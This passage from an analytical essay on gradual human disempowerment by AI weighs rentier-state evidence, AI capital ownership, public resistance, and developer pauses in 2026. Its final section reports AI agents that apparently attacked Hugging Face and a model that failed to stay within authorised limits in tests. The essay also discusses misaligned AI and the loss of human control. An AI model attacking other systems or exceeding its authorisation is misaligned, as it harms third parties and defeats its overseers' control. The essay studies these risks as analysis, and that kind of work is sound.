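Oil states suggest what happens when rulers stop needing taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. Because citizens pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

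Other evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, some since 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken over their oil industries and kept more of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and AI profits might do little harm to democracy if they were widely shared.

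Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it still is one. This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before the AI profits arrive. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, collect its taxes and serve in its army. No oil state has stopped needing people altogether, so none fully tests the argument.

The Gulf states also cast doubt on the idea that being needed gives people leverage. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote, and employers can replace them. Citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, receive generous public services. Planters in the American South likewise depended completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed therefore gives people power only if they can collectively withhold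 their work without being easily replaced or punished.

This weakens the prediction that rulers will neglect anyone they don't need. It is less reassuring about reversal, because Gulf citizens who wanted a different government would have few ways to insist on one. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and evidence, beyond cases like the rentier states. Researchers could look for such evidence in countries that replaced conscripts with professional soldiers, or farm workers with machines, by checking whether the people no longer needed lost political influence.

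### Who would own the machines

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique in the form of rough notes, argues that a loss of wages would not disempower everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if they earn wages, governments can tax those wages. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners, executives and officials end up with most of the power.

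Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. The poorer nine-tenths of the population receive 50 of the wages and own a tenth of the capital, so their income is 54. AI then triples output to 300 and replaces all the workers. Their income falls to 30, all from their tenth of the capital. If the government takes 30% of all capital income and shares it equally among the whole population, the poorer nine-tenths receive 81 from the government and keep 21 of their own, or 102 in total.

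Their income has nearly doubled, but the government now pays four-fifths of it. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as shifting the burden. People have protected their living standards by relying on the state, just when the state has less reason to listen to them. Unlike workers, people with no saleable skill cannot fall back on a wage if they lose a benefit.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live mainly on state payments, do little paid work and couldn't fight in a war, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. So a vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But their governments still depend on other people's work, including that of the officials who count the votes. A ruler who didn't depend on that work could cancel an election at much less risk.

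The critique's author finds it hard to see how the leaders of the strongest countries and companies could lose power too, unless the AI is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. With truthful AI advisers, these leaders would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though the AI does what its developers want is one-tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

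Defenders of the gradual account reply that leaders can keep formal power without having real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. This example is weak support for a gradual loss, however, because British kings knew they were losing power and resisted. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and Parliament had him tried and beheaded. James II lost his throne in 1688. Leaders who noticed that AI was displacing them would presumably resist too.

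People who have lost all influence over the government are in much the same position whether a machine or twelve executives took it from them. But the difference matters a good deal for whether they can recover it, because executives can quarrel, change their minds or die.

The critique also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. That is possible, but people can't be sure in advance that an AI will govern well, which is a reason to keep the ability to take decisions back.

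### Whether people would act in time

A gradual loss gives people time to respond, whereas a coup may come without warning. The same critique suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problems appear, because people will understand them better by then and will have more capable AI to help. But this argument assumes that people will still be able to respond, and a gradual loss would reduce the leverage they need to do so.

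Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will react much sooner. He objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause a sudden social upheaval, or "social singularity", possibly before such AI exists.

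His criticism is a convincing argument against treating the gradual loss as a forecast. Trends in AI adoption will not simply continue if millions of people object. But opposition can fail, and some conflicts would speed up the loss, for example if a frightened government automated its police. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which would weaken two of the public's main defences. Nobody has measured which of these forces is stronger.

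The sociologist Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, points out that democracy has hardly ever been overturned in countries with a national income above $10,000 per person. Most countries that lead in AI adoption are well above that level. However, every democracy in that record relied on human workers and soldiers, so the record doesn't show how durable a rich democracy would be without them.

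Competition between countries could help or hinder recovery. In the gradual account, it forces each country to adopt AI whether or not its people want to. But rival countries also provide refuge for dissidents, examples of better government and, sometimes, armies that bring a dictatorship down. The longest-lasting regimes MacAskill describes therefore require that competition has ended, or that no country can successfully attack another. Strong rivalry could cause the loss of public power while making it less likely to last for centuries. The two accounts are compatible only if competition first drives people out of power and then stops.

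### The pauses of 2026

Several leading AI developers slowed down voluntarily in 2026, which shows that competition does not make restraint impossible. In July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

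Its rival Anthropic had moved the other way in February. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe had thus affected a company that had made safety central to its public image. Yet Anthropic could still choose to pause after giving up its unconditional promise, and in August it said that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

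These events are evidence that developers can stop for a while, even at some disadvantage to themselves, but much weaker evidence that the public could reverse a loss of power. The companies made the decisions themselves, mostly after their own systems had caused alarm, and the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks. Withholding a new model is also far easier than withdrawing one that other people depend on. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, no hospital or tax office had reorganised its work around the model, so nobody had to rehire staff.

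There would be much stronger evidence that such a loss can be reversed if a government handed most of its tax collection or policing to AI and then took the work back against the wishes of the supplier and its own leaders. The closest case so far is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the courts helped to stop. But the judges, the lawyers and the officials who had to carry out the refunds were all people, and the government still needed them.
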